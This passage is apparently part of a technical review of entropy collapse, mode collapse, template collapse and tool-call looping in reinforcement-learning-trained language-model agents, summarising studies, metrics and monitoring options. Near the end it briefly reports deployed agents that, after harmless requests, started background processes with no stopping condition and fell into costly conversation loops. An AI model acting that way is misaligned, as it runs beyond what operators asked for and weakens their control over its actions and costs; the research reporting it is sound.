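They then limited updates on the few tokens with the highest covariance. One version, KL-Cov, penalised changes from those tokens' earlier probabilities. When entropy under ordinary GRPO had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times as high. Average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The fixed bonus also kept entropy up but without such gains, so it seems to matter more which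 tokens keep their alternatives than how high the average entropy is.

Lowering entropy does not reliably help either. Chen, Li and colleagues found that some models, including ones from the Qwen-Math, Llama and QwQ families, improved even when trained with random rewards. Entropy also fell during this training, but the researchers do not attribute the gains to clipping or to the lower entropy.

Petrenko and colleagues argue that entropy throughout training matters more than its final value. Runs in which entropy collapsed early did worse, while runs that differed only in the last few steps performed about the same. They also report that accuracy rises with the entropy accumulated up to a checkpoint. That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both tend to grow as training goes on. The comparison between whole runs is more convincing, particularly on AppWorld, where a model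 whose entropy collapsed early did much worse than models whose entropy stayed steady.

An early, rapid fall in entropy is worth investigating, but low entropy at the end of a successful run probably is not.

### A search agent that stopped exploring

Verma gives the clearest account of such a fall in a tool-using agent, a 4-billion-parameter model that Verma trained to answer questions by searching a fixed collection of Wikipedia text. In the first version, policy entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats per token over 250 steps. The agent's attempts at each question grew more alike and earned more similar rewards, and learning stalled. The run did not crash, and Verma warns that reward can look flat but acceptable in this state.

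In the next versions, Verma tried the field's fixes for entropy collapse on a small scale. An entropy bonus either failed to stop the fall or made the output incoherent, depending on its size. Raising the upper clipping limit delayed the collapse. Only limiting the high-covariance tokens, the other method from Cui and colleagues, kept entropy in a usable range. Entropy settled near 0.73 and then drifted down towards 0.64.

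The agent seemed to improve during that slow decline. Between steps 500 and 750, its accuracy rose by 8.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 5.6 on another. But each set had only about 36 questions, so the gains amount to three more correct answers on the first and two more on the second. In Verma's larger tests, with 500 questions per set, the same model scored lower, but this version still ranked best.

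Entropy levels differed widely between runs, even for the same kind of agent doing the same work. The first version started at 0.188 and the most successful one stayed above 0.6, so an alarm threshold taken from one run would have been useless for the other. Verma also describes a run where entropy stayed up but accuracy rose and fell, and others where low entropy went with better performance. Verma advises reading entropy together with validation scores.

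### The Echo Trap

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, studied collapse in four environments:

- Bandit, a single choice between options with uncertain payoffs
- Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes and cannot pull them back
- Frozen Lake, a walk across a grid where the agent sometimes slips
- WebShop, a simulated online shop

The models were small, with 0.5 billion parameters for the first three and 3 billion for WebShop. Each batch had eight starting situations with 16 attempts at each, and an attempt lasted at most five turns. Training used either GRPO or PPO (proximal policy optimization), which adds a second model to estimate how much reward to expect.

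In Bandit and Sokoban, performance improved at first and then collapsed. Early attempts at Bandit contained varied reasoning about what the options' names might mean, but later ones repeated the same phrases and reached the same choice. The researchers call this the Echo Trap, because the model trains on its own output, which reinforces whatever wording happened to come before a reward. WebShop training did not collapse, probably because the model was already fairly good at the task.

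The most useful early sign was the spread of rewards between attempts at the same task. These are the three PPO runs for which the paper gives the timing:

| Environment | Reward spread | Average reward | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | dropped sharply at step 40 | collapsed at step 90 | 50 steps |
| Bandit | reached its low around step 70 | peaked at step 120 | 50 steps |
| Sokoban | collapsed near step 10 | collapsed near step 10 | none |

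This evidence comes from only three runs, and the researchers identified the signs after they knew how the runs had ended. Reward spread is also ambiguous in the same way as entropy, because it falls to zero both when every attempt succeeds and when every attempt fails. In Frozen Lake it dropped while performance was close to its best, so at step 40 a developer could reasonably have concluded that the agent had mastered the game.

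Still, when the researchers discarded the quarter of starting situations with the least reward spread, the Frozen Lake run stayed stable for 140 steps instead of 100. Discarding half prevented the collapse.

Entropy was harder to interpret. It declined steadily in a healthy GRPO run on Frozen Lake, but rose rapidly and swung erratically as the GRPO runs on Bandit and Sokoban collapsed. An alarm set only for low entropy could have missed those collapses, and one set for any fall in entropy would have gone off during the healthy run.

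### Varied reasoning that ignores the input

High and steady entropy is not proof of health either. An agent can produce many different lines of reasoning that have nothing to do with the situation in front of it. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse, and use a standard identity to separate it from useful variety:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

X is everything in the model's context before it reasons, and Z is the reasoning it then writes. H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning across all inputs. H(Z|X) is the variety that remains when the input is fixed, and training software usually tracks this as entropy. I(X;Z) is the mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning reveals about the input that produced it.

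Suppose two models each receive two equally common inputs and produce four equally common phrasings overall. In one model, either input can lead to any of the four phrasings. In the other, each input has two phrasings of its own.

| | All four phrasings shared | Two phrasings reserved for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Total entropy, H(Z) | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Entropy for a fixed input, H(Z given X) | 2 bits | 1 bit |
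| Mutual information, I(X;Z) | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The two models have the same total entropy, but the input can be identified exactly from the second model's phrasing and not at all from the first's. The entropy that developers usually watch is higher in the first model, so it would make the worse model look healthier.

Combining the two quantities gives four regimes:

| | Reasoning depends on the input | Reasoning ignores the input |
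|---|---|---|
| Varies between attempts | diverse reasoning | template collapse |
| Much the same each time | compressed reasoning | low-entropy collapse |

Wang, Gui and colleagues consider diverse reasoning the goal. Compressed reasoning still responds to the input but is too rigid for good exploration. Entropy can detect the two regimes in the bottom row but cannot distinguish between them, and it does not detect template collapse.

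#### The retrieval test

Nobody can compute mutual information exactly for long passages of text, so *RAGEN-2* estimates it with a matching test. The test takes a batch of P inputs and several pieces of reasoning for each. It calculates how probable each piece of reasoning is under the model after each of the P inputs, then checks whether the input that produced it gives the highest probability. If the reasoning has lost all connection to the input, the test picks the right input only 1 time in P, or 1.56% of the time with 64 inputs. The test reuses attempts from training and needs no second model.

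A related score measures how much more probable the reasoning is after its true input than after the average input in the batch. It falls to about zero in template collapse.

Bad reasoning can also pass the test. If a model copied part of the question into its reasoning and then ignored it, the reasoning would still be easy to match to the right input. The test can therefore detect reasoning that no longer depends on the input, but not reasoning that mentions the input and gets it wrong.

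#### How well it predicts performance

Across training runs with different settings, the best version of the mutual-information score had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. The paper concludes that higher entropy indicates lower task success, but correlations this close to zero mostly suggest that entropy carried little information about success. A correlation of 0.39 is moderate, so mutual information would also misjudge many runs. In the runs the paper plots, however, mutual information began to fall well before task success did, while entropy stayed high.

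Most of these experiments used a 3-billion-parameter model, and the tasks included Sokoban, Frozen Lake, web shopping, mathematics and programming. It is an open question whether much larger models develop template collapse in the same way.

#### Why an entropy bonus can hide the problem

An entropy bonus rewards variety regardless of the input, so varied generic phrases earn it as easily as relevant ones. Only the task reward favours reasoning that fits the situation, and only when attempts at the same task earn different rewards. *RAGEN-2* proves that the task's contribution to the update is at most a constant times the standard deviation of those rewards, so the task contributes little when the rewards barely differ. The bonus and the usual penalty for moving away from the original model remain at full strength. Entropy then stays high while the reasoning drifts towards phrases that would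 fit any input.

To test this explanation, the researchers sorted Sokoban tasks by how much the rewards varied between attempts and trained four models, each on one quarter of the tasks at every step:

| Variation in reward | Task success | Mutual-information score | Reasoning entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| highest quarter | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
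| lowest quarter | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

The mutual-information score fell steadily, and task success fell from 21% in the highest quarter to 11% in the lowest. Entropy was almost as high in the lowest quarter as in the highest, so a developer who looked only at entropy would have seen little sign of the drop in success.

The proposed remedy is to train only on tasks whose rewards vary enough. In one Sokoban comparison, this raised success from 12.9% to 23.6% and the mutual-information score from 0.83 to 1.80. In the same comparison, another filter kept all the tasks but only the best and worst attempts at each. It raised success to 16.8% but lowered the mutual-information score to 0.20. Mutual information and performance can therefore move in opposite directions, so a low score is a reason to read the model's reasoning but does not by itself show that the model performs badly.

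Filtering also depends on rewards that reflect the agent's choices. When the researchers made Frozen Lake more slippery, more of the variation in rewards came from luck, mutual information fell and entropy rose. Filtering no longer helped at 80% randomness and above.

### A fall in entropy with no gain in reward

Entropy also falls during healthy training, so Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, count a sustained fall as collapse only when reward plateaus too. They trained a 9-billion-parameter agent that researches questions about images by searching the web and reading pages, with up to 75 rounds of tool use.

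Even small losses of entropy are serious in long runs. An early decision about which person or source to investigate determines what the agent can find later. The losses also add up. If each of 75 independent choices loses 0.05 bits of entropy, the whole run loses 3.75 bits, and the effective number of different paths falls by a factor of about 13. Over five choices, the same loss per choice reduces the number by only about a sixth, for example from 100 paths to 84.

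When the rule detects a collapse, the software restores the model and optimizer state from the last checkpoint before the collapse began. It then strengthens the entropy bonus, lowers the learning rate and continues training until reward levels off again. Tai and colleagues prefer this to a strong bonus from the start because the model already explores a lot early in training, and extra randomness could stop it from building on its first successes.

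The rule would not raise an alarm during the rapid early phase that Cui and colleagues observed, when entropy and accuracy change together. It would also not raise one during the slow decline in Verma's most successful run, as long as accuracy kept rising. But it cannot distinguish a model that has stopped improving too early from one that has learned all it can, because both show low entropy and flat reward. One reason to go back and train with more exploration is to find out which it is. If reward then climbs higher than before, the model had stopped too early.

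Template collapse would escape the rule entirely, since entropy need not fall.

The evidence for the rollback is thin. The paper shows the rollback in one main run, which resumed from step 20 with several changes, including to the bonus and the learning rate. The finished agent ranked first among models of similar size on five of six benchmarks, but its training recipe had two other new components, so the ranking doesn't show how much the rollback contributed.

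### What an operator can still measure

A deployed model's parameters normally stay fixed, so the feedback that causes entropy collapse has stopped. If policy entropy changes after deployment, the agent is facing different situations, or someone has changed the harness, the sampling settings or the model. An operator may still receive a model whose entropy collapsed during training, but the collapse will not get worse with use.

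Several of the training signals are also unavailable by then:

| Signal | What it requires | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of probability and advantage | token probabilities and rewards during training | not available |
| Reward spread | several graded attempts at the same task | only in repeated tests with known outcomes |
| Policy entropy | the model's token probabilities | only if the operator runs the model or the provider supplies them |
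| Mutual information between input and reasoning | full reasoning text, and its probability after other inputs | mainly for operators who run the model themselves |
| Length of reasoning | token counts | often available |
| Action entropy | the action log | available |

Reasoning length is easy to collect but hard to interpret. Wang, Gui and colleagues found that it declined during training in eight environments, and they regard this as a behavioural sign of template collapse. But a model may also write less because it has learned to solve a task efficiently.

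The Long-MDR rule can't be applied to most live runs, because it compares entropy with reward and those runs aren't graded. When a provider releases a new model version, an operator can apply a similar rule by running the old and new versions several times each on the same test tasks. If the new version's attempts are more alike, the narrowing looks like mastery when they also succeed more often, and a loss of variety without visible benefit when they succeed no more often.

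The retrieval test could be adapted to action logs. An operator who knows the type of task in each run can check how well it predicts the agent's actions. An agent that searches, reads, edits and tests in the same proportions for every task would have normal action entropy but no mutual information between task and actions. *RAGEN-2* tested only reasoning text, so it is not known whether this measure would predict failure. A low value may also be harmless, since some agents rightly follow the same routine for every request.

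## What does fine-tuning do to variety, and does it reach an agent's actions?

Mode collapse is a loss of variety in a model's outputs after training, in which a few kinds of answer displace other valid ones. If a collapsed model writes ten stories from one prompt, they may all be much the same. Researchers first observed this in generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generative model that sometimes learned to reproduce only a few of the kinds of example in its training data. Mode collapse concerns finished outputs, unlike entropy collapse and template collapse.

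Researchers suspected early on that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, reduces variety in language models' answers. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), a 2024 paper by Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made summaries less varied, both among answers to one prompt and across prompts, but made no meaningful difference to variety in instruction following. Later studies attributed the loss of variety to different stages of training, depending on the task.

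### Which stage removes the variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* followed the Olmo 3 model family through post-training, all the training after a model has learned to predict text. The researchers compared 13 versions with 7 billion parameters each on 15 tasks, including mathematics, programming, summaries, stories and questions about values. Each version wrote 16 answers to every prompt. Software turned each answer into a vector representing its meaning, and the researchers measured semantic diversity as the average distance between these vectors.

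The versions belong to three lineages:

- Think writes out its reasoning before it answers. It first learned from about 2.3 million worked examples that two other models had generated.
- Instruct answers directly. It started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources.
- RL-Zero skipped fine-tuning and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

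Between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Think and Instruct also went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. The table gives the change at each stage in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks:

| Lineage | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
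| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its diversity at the first stage, probably because its examples came from only two models. Instruct started from that narrowed model, which had 38% of the base model's diversity. Its own fine-tuning, on broader data, raised this to 62%, but DPO then removed much of the restored diversity, and the two lineages ended almost equally narrow.

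Reinforcement learning slightly increased Think's diversity, mainly on programming and summaries, and slightly reduced Instruct's. Both lineages used the same method, so the researchers attribute the difference to the starting point, since Think had almost no diversity left to lose and Instruct still had some. On one set of school mathematics problems, Instruct lost another 37% of the base model's diversity at this stage. RL-Zero stayed close to the base model's diversity but was much less accurate. Its versions solved 50–61% of the same problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

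Counting distinct words would have missed the loss. On story prompts, Think's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final model, while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The final model used varied wording for similar stories. A language model acting as judge preferred these stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Fine-grained action labels can miss a loss of variety in the same way that word counts do.

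Turning off Think's written reasoning lowered its accuracy on hard tasks but did not restore the variety. The researchers conclude that the collapse is in the trained parameters, so an operator cannot undo it by making the model answer directly.

Some of the variety was lost because the model made fewer kinds of mistakes, which is harmless. To separate this from a real loss of options, the researchers measured diversity again among correct answers only. 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, 57–64% on mathematics, 38% on one programming benchmark, and less than 10% on another. How much of a fall in diversity reflects lost options rather than fewer errors therefore depends on the task.

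### Fine-tuning can also add variety

Instruct's partial recovery fits a more general result. Skobelev and colleagues measured variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, which is the Σp² that Ma and colleagues used for agents' actions. They compared models with their target data by dividing the model's chance by the data's. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the data, a ratio of 2 means it has half as many effective choices, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied.

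They fine-tuned four models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. Beyond roughly 3,000 training examples, the ratios for all four stayed within 10% of 1 on every survey. On programming problems, they compared the structure of programs instead of looking for exact matches. Two models started out more varied than the human solutions and two less varied, and fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level.

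This happens because supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match the probabilities in its data. Skobelev and colleagues prove that

|C(model) − C(target)| ≤ √KL

where C is the chance of a match and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures in nats how badly the model's probabilities fit the target's. If KL is 0.01, the two chances can differ by at most 0.1.

Fine-tuning on little data can make a model's answers less varied. One model that started near the human level reached a ratio of 2.22 on an American survey before it recovered. Part of the reason is noise in the small sample. Suppose a model estimates a fair coin's chance of heads from a few flips and is equally likely to settle on 60% or 40%. Its estimate is right on average, but in either case two flips it generates will match 52% of the time instead of 50%. Other errors have the opposite effect. A model that starts with nearly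 even probabilities stays too varied until it learns which answers are common.

The Olmo results are consistent with this, because fine-tuning moves a model towards the variety of its data. If the data come from two similar models, a model that learns to imitate them perfectly will also produce outputs with little variety. An agent trained on one expert model's traces would presumably copy that model's habits, although Skobelev and colleagues did not test agents.

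### How reward concentrates answers

Reinforcement learning doesn't try to match a set of examples. It raises average reward, and Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this objective causes collapse by itself, however well the model explores. In an idealised model where training adjusts the probability of each answer directly, they show that

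d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ

Here p is an answer's probability and A is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the average reward. The probability multiplies the advantage because the model learns from an answer only as often as it gives that answer.

Suppose a problem has two correct answers, X and Y, each with a reward of 1. The model answers X 50% of the time, Y 30% of the time, and gives a wrong answer with no reward 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.8, so X and Y both have an advantage of 0.2. But X gets a push of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, while Y gets only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If training follows the equation until the wrong answer falls to 1%, X rises to about 78% and Y falls to about 21%, even though Y is also correct.

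The drift in this example depends on the wrong answer. If X and Y were the only possible answers, both would earn exactly the average reward, their advantages would be zero, and the equation would predict no drift. Sinha and colleagues write that collapse does not require unequal rewards, but with just two equally good answers, only sampling noise could start it. The drift also slows as wrong answers become rare, so an "inevitable" collapse could still be slow.

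The usual penalty for moving away from the original model weakens the argument further. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that with this penalty, each correct answer gains in proportion to its original probability if every correct answer is known during training. X and Y could then rise to at most 62.5% and 37.5%, with their ratio unchanged.

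In practice, training uses only sampled answers, and the sample often misses rare ones. Gai and colleagues prove that training is therefore more likely to reinforce the more probable correct answers. How far a model collapses thus depends on the penalty and the number of samples as well as the objective.

Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the share of attempts that gave the same answer. If ten attempts give X five times, Y three times and the wrong answer twice, each X earns 1/0.5 = 2 and each Y earns 1/0.3 = 3.33. Both answers then collect 10 in total, and neither gains from being more common. They tested this on puzzles with many valid solutions, using a 4-billion-parameter model, and measured the share of valid solutions that the model found:

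| Puzzle | Ordinary GRPO | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| cause-and-effect graphs | 16% | 44% |
| three-dimensional structures | 32% | 90% |
| logical expressions | 10% | 61% |

With the correction, an ideal model would give each answer with a probability proportional to its reward, which is less attractive when some answers are merely adequate. If there are two possible answers, with rewards of 1 and 0.5, the model would give the worse one a third of the time.

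The correction also preserves only the variety of final outcomes. In a small grid world, 35 paths led to one goal and 7 led to another with the same reward. After ordinary training, the agent went to the first goal almost every time. The corrected agent kept visiting both but still settled on a few paths to each, so an agent's action log can be repetitive even when its outcomes vary.

### What a score on single answers misses

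Most benchmarks grade one answer per question, and that grade depends only on the total probability of correct answers. In the example above, a model that gives X 50% of the time and Y 30% of the time scores 80%, the same as a model that gives X 80% of the time and never gives Y.

The difference appears when a model answers the same problem repeatedly. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Think with its reasoning turned off and a mathematics version of RL-Zero both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems, but the RL-Zero version's correct answers were twice as diverse. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised its score by 15 points and Think's by 7. On the school mathematics problems, the same method raised the base model's score by 24 points but the full Think model's by only 0.4, because Think's 16 answers were nearly identical and already mostly right.

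A deployed system can lose variety unnoticed for the same reason. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a system that selected content for users. They browsed less and stopped scrolling sooner, but their click rate stayed flat. The operators confirmed the cause only after one to two weeks, when they calculated the entropy of the system's outputs. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites another case from the same work, in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluations while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. Both cases concern a system's outputs, not its tool calls.

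Narrow habits would matter less if a model could still change them on request. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of disagreements about cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. Whether they used fine-tuning, DPO or RLHF, that side became the default, and the models also became worse at taking the other side when told to. The main problem was that the models could no longer recognise which answer fitted the requested view. Training them only to recognise the fitting answer restored much of their ability to take the other side and left the default largely in place.

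### From text to tool calls

An agent's text and its tool use can vary independently. For example, an agent might describe every plan in the same phrases but still choose different tools. None of the agent studies below measured both kinds of variety in one model before and after tuning, so the link between them is an inference.

*Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) provides the closest comparison. It examined four computer-terminal agents after reinforcement learning, comparing a score called self-entropy with how much each agent's first three commands varied between attempts. One agent with a self-entropy of 0.78 scored 0.80 for varied openings, and another with 0.72 scored 0.76. The two measures moved together, but the gap is small, and the paper does not present varied openings as the main source of success.

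In *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that variety in words did not carry over to actions for an agent trained by reinforcement learning in ALFWorld, a simulated household. When they penalised repeated words as the model wrote, its score for varied action types hardly changed, from 0.050 to 0.049 with one kind of penalty and 0.046 with another. A training reward aimed directly at varied action types raised the score to 0.078, but success fell from 92% to 87%.

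The same study shows what a narrow agent can lose. Asked to put a spray bottle in a cabinet, the ordinary agent succeeded in all eight runs and took the same route in seven. (The researchers do not report its routes before reinforcement learning, so training may not be the cause.) On tasks with known alternative solutions, they compared it with an agent trained to vary where it went:

| Condition | Ordinary agent | Agent trained for varied routes |
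|---|---|---|
| normal task | 99% | 98% |
| user forbids certain locations | 77% | 85% |
| needed locations become unavailable | 78% | 85% |

Under normal conditions, the ordinary agent's success rate gave no hint of the weakness.

Other studies measured actions, but their results differ in direction. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) reports that post-training made Llama 3.1 models easier to exploit in games like rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player loses. Those choices are single moves, however, not long sequences of tool calls. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) reports that the number of different tools per run dropped quickly during reinforcement learning and then stayed flat, unless training included a reward for diversity. With that reward, the agent also became more accurate.

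In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), a 2-billion-parameter model chose repeatedly between options with uncertain payoffs. The share of options it tried had fallen after 10,000 training updates, but after 30,000 it was 12% higher than at the start. In *DIVE* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained an agent on tasks that drew on 373 tools. The number of distinct patterns of tool calls grew over 100 steps of reinforcement learning as accuracy improved. This suggests that varied training tasks can keep an agent from settling into one routine, but the count covers batches of 512 tasks, so it does not show whether repeated attempts at one task became more varied.

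Training can also make an agent less repetitive within each run. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, reinforcement learning cut exact repetitions from between 35 and 48 per run to about one. Before training, the agents retried the identical command after about half of all errors, compared with less than 1% afterwards. An agent's runs could therefore become more similar to each other, lowering trajectory entropy, while the actions within each run became more varied, which could raise action entropy.

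### A new version has a new normal

When an agent's working habits improve, its action counts can change as much as they would from a fault. *LEGO-RL* (2026) compared 420 runs of a coding agent from the start of reinforcement learning with 420 from the end. The average number of files the agent explored before its first edit rose from 3.5 to 6.9, and the share of runs in which it reread a file it had edited rose from 74% to 98%. The agent also solved tasks more reliably.

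Suppose the old version of an agent typically searches once, reads three files, edits twice and tests twice. Its action entropy is 1.91 bits. If the new version reads seven files and otherwise works the same way, its action entropy is 1.61 bits. An alarm set to go off below 1.7 bits would go off on an ordinary run of the new, more careful version.

Fine-tuning can make an agent's runs longer or shorter. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), the median run fell from 150 steps to 98 on one benchmark and from 102 to 78 on another. In *CodeMidas* (2026), the average run grew from 37 to 50 turns when the agent repaired existing software but fell from 155 to 123 when it built whole programs. Run length and policy entropy can also move in opposite directions. In *SWE-Master* (2026), entropy declined steadily during training while reward and the number of turns rose.

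A new model version doesn't always change the mix of actions. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) compared a fine-tuned model with its successor after reinforcement learning on 500 software tasks. The share of some action types changed in two harnesses, but no type changed significantly in two others. Switching the harness made a much larger difference than switching the model.

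An operator who updates a model therefore needs runs of the new version before deciding what counts as unusual. A jump in diversity on the day of an update is weak evidence of a fault, but it is stronger evidence if the model, harness and tasks haven't changed.

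## Why do tool-using agents loop, and how are loops caught?

An agent can also start repeating itself mid-run, without any change to its model or harness. In *DeLoop*, Chen and colleagues count a step as a loop if it repeats an earlier call and gets the same result, even if other steps came in between. Their software ignores differences in spacing and argument order, but the results must match exactly. The loop rate is the share of runs with at least one such step.

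One example is an agent that counts clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool finds the next unvisited server, and another marks a server as visited. A search returned the server at row 3, column 0. After some useful work, the agent repeated the search twice and got the same server both times because it had not marked that server as visited. It did so later in the run, so a loop in this sense can be a brief lapse in a run that is otherwise making progress.

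### Lost records and unused ones

Harnesses often shorten the history of a long run to fit the model's context window, the amount of text the model can process at once. Chen and colleagues measured how this affects looping on CodeGym, a benchmark that turns programming problems into tasks for agents with tools. Once the history passed 4,096 tokens, the harness kept the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and replaced the rest with a summary. The model Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history and in 57.3% with summaries. When the harness summarised at 2,048 tokens instead, the loop rate rose to 64.7%. Three Gemini models also looped more with summaries on the same tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 33.1% to 61.9%.

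To test whether missing records were responsible, the researchers took 300 points shortly after a summary in Qwen3-8B's runs. At each point, they sampled the agent's next action eight times with the record of its latest completed call and eight times with that record removed. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

Lost memory only partly explains the loops, since the agent also looped in 29.0% of runs with nothing removed from its context. Even with summaries, the agent repeated a call whose exact text was still in the context in 25.2% of runs. Summaries designed to preserve a list of past actions did not help much, with loop rates between 52.0% and 62.7%.

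The record of a call seems to lose its influence as more text follows it. The researchers went back to 150 points where the agent had looped and tested how often it would repeat the call. It did so 4.9% of the time immediately after the original call, 16.5% of the time with all the later history in between, and 53.3% of the time with the record deleted.

A record of a failed call can even encourage a repeat, because the model can copy the call from its context. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied agents, built on small language models, that repeat a call they have just seen fail. Removing the failed call takes away the text to copy, but the model can still arrive at the same wrong call from the goal, the tool descriptions and the earlier steps. This may differ from the CodeGym result because a failed call, unlike a completed one, leaves the model without an answer it can use.

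### Results that tell the agent nothing new

If a tool returns the same thing every time, the model gets little new information that would change its next action. Zenkri and Brock (2026) found evidence for this in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, using a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving joints. Each joint can block others, so the agent has to discover the order in which they move. OpenAI's o1 model chose which joint to try, and a robot arm moved it. The model received either camera images or an exact description of the joints' positions. It reached an 80% success rate in 11 steps with ordinary images and in 15 with the exact description.

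GPT-4o often misread the images, so the researchers tested whether errors could help. In a simulated lockbox, they randomly gave it false reports of what its last action had done. Its success rate rose from 23.3% with accurate reports to about 66% when 40% of the reports were false, then fell as the share of false reports increased.

Zenkri and Brock also found fewer loops when observations were noisier. They define a loop as any sequence of three or more actions that occurs at least twice in a trial. About 80% of trials contained one when all reports were accurate. The share was about 26% lower at the 40% noise level, then rose again. Their explanation is that when a joint does not move, the puzzle stays the same, so the model receives the same description and tends to make the same choices. A false report changes the description. Because their definition counts only actions, the fall in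 loops reflects a change in the agent's behaviour. Under the DeLoop definition, changing the observations would lower the count even if the agent behaved as before.

The evidence linking loops to failure is weaker. Loops had a correlation of −0.69 with success, but a successful trial ends early, so it has fewer chances to contain a repeat. The definition of a loop is also lenient. An agent that picked joints at random for 20 steps, the limit in the robot trials, would repeat a sequence of three choices about 75% of the time. The simulation had only 30 trials at each noise level, and both models are now old.

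Feeding false results to a working agent would be dangerous. A message explaining why nothing changed might be a safer way to give the model something new, although Zenkri and Brock did not test this.

### Code with no limit

Sometimes the harness keeps the agent going. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, looked for places in agent software where model calls, tool calls or handoffs between agents can repeat without an effective limit. Their program, IAL-Scan, examines the code without running it:

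1. It maps how model calls, tools and stored messages lead to one another, including connections that an agent framework makes behind the scenes.
2. It finds cycles in this map that can repeatedly spend money or add to the agent's memory.
3. It checks whether a limit, such as a maximum number of turns, covers the whole cycle. A limit on an inner loop does not stop an outer one.
4. It removes common kinds of harmless repetition, such as reading through pages of search results, and a language model then filters the remaining cases.

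In 6,549 public projects, IAL-Scan reported 74 problems, and human reviewers confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. The most common were retries without a limit (17), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no maximum number of turns (14).

In one NVIDIA virtual assistant, whenever the model returned neither a tool call nor text, the code added a message asking for a real output and called the model again, with no limit on the number of attempts. A diversity monitor could miss this loop because the agent takes no tool actions while it is stuck, so the action log stops growing and its entropy doesn't change. The loop would show up in the number and cost of model calls.

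Reviewers confirmed the 68 faults by reading code, so the count does not measure how often agents run out of control in practice. The affected projects are less than 1% of those scanned. A review of alerts from two other methods found seven faults that IAL-Scan had missed. IAL-Scan also does not look for agents that fail to make progress even though their code is sound.

An agent can also start a process that never ends. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes deployed agents with access to email, Discord and a file system. They got stuck in costly conversation loops and, after harmless requests, started background processes with no stopping condition. Limiting an agent's turns would not necessarily stop a process it had already started.

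### Do loops cause failure?

Chen and colleagues found that looping runs failed more often than other runs in all six of their models, though the size of the gap varied. With summaries in use, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the rest, while Qwen3-8B failed 85% of its looping runs and 68% of the rest.

Hard tasks could explain at least part of this gap, because they take more steps and longer runs have more opportunities to loop. Loops were also more common later in a run, making up 4% of Qwen3-8B's first five steps and 43% of steps 16 to 20. Repeated calls that returned new information were also associated with failure. With full histories, runs containing such a repeat had 2.0 times the odds of failure of runs without one. The ratio for exact loops was 1.6. A call that returns new information isn't wasted, so its association with failure probably reflects longer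 runs and harder tasks.

Experiments that remove loops are more informative than these comparisons. When the harness refused to run repeated calls, the share of Qwen3-8B's runs with a loop of executed calls fell from 57.3% to 5.7%, but the success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.3%. The agent still spent turns proposing the blocked calls, so this does not test what would happen if it used those turns well.

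Training the model to avoid loops frees the turns it would have spent looping. For Qwen3-8B, this again left success almost unchanged, at 25.9%, but Qwen3-14B rose from 45.1% to 52.3% and Qwen3-32B from 37.7% to 44.8%. Loops may therefore prevent larger models from completing some tasks, while the 8-billion-parameter model may usually lack a better move. Training can also change more than looping, so some of the gain may have other causes.

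### Catching exact repeats

The simplest detector stores each call and its result, then checks whether the latest pair has appeared before. The DeLoop rule flags the first repeat anywhere in a run. Chen and colleagues note that OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents, labels an agent "stuck" only after four consecutive identical calls with identical results. The delay gives the agent time to recover, but an agent that alternates between two useless calls never triggers the rule.

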